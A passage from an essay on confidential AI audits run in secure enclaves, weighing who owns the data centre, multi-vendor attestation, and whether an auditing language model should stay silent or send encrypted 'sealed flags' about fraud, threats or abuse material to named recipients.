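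The objection is strongest when one side of an audit owns the data centre. AVERI tested Google's model in a data centre that Google owned. There is no reason to think Google would attack its own servers to read AVERI's prompts, but an enclave is supposed to protect the prompts whatever Google intends. A cheap improvement would be to use a data centre that neither side owns, with cameras and a rule that nobody enters alone.

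Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves to read them.

### Silence or a sealed flag

A language model checking agents' transcripts in an enclave might read the double-counted revenue entry from the earlier example. The two sides have to decide in advance whether the model should ignore or report such entries.

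The auditor in a box ignores it, since the signed plan doesn't cover fraud. There is a good case for this, because people will trust an enclave with their chats only if it does what the plan says and nothing more. A program that checks every chat for crimes does the kind of general search that the judges in the baseball case feared. Even if it wrongly flagged only one chat in 10,000, a search of 20 million chats would expose 2,000 innocent people.

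But the drawback of silence is that if a program reads a plan to kill someone and then deletes its memory, nobody decides what to do about the plan, whereas a human evaluator who read it would at least have to make that decision.

The alternative is a sealed flag, an encrypted message that only a named recipient can open. Rowstron's system comes closest to having one. After each session, it encrypts a full log of the auditor's reasoning so that only the audited company can read it, and the evaluator gets a copy it cannot open. The log lets the company later prove how the auditor reached its answers. The company would be the wrong recipient for evidence of its own fraud, but the program could just as easily encrypt a message for somebody else.

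The program should probably flag a few serious matters and report nothing else. Who receives a flag should depend on what the program finds.

| What the program finds | Who can open the flag | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A match with a known child abuse image | The company's reporting staff, with a notice to an arbitrator | The company has to report the image, and the arbitrator can check that it did |
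| A serious threat to someone's life | A trained reviewer at the company, within hours | The company can identify the user |
| Signs that managers are hiding a crime or a serious danger | An arbitrator, who can inform the board | The managers may be involved |
| Trade secrets, legal advice, minor offences | Nobody | The program stays silent |

The revenue entry would go to the arbitrator. The evaluator should not be able to open any of the flags, because each could contain a whole paragraph from the company's files, far more than the twenty answers could reveal. Even without opening a flag, an evaluator who learned that it existed would know something was wrong. The program should therefore send every recipient a message of the same length after every run, using filler when there is nothing to report. The contract should also set a deadline for opening the messages, or a warning could sit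 unread.

No public AI audit appears to have used a sealed flag. A program that can flag fraud is searching for fraud, so its finds are not accidental, much as the Deutsche Bahn inspectors' find was deliberate because the Commission had briefed them. The two sides should therefore list the flags openly as part of the audit's scope. Managers committing fraud would then know what the program looks for and could remove the evidence first, so the flags would mostly catch users' crimes and problems managers had not noticed.
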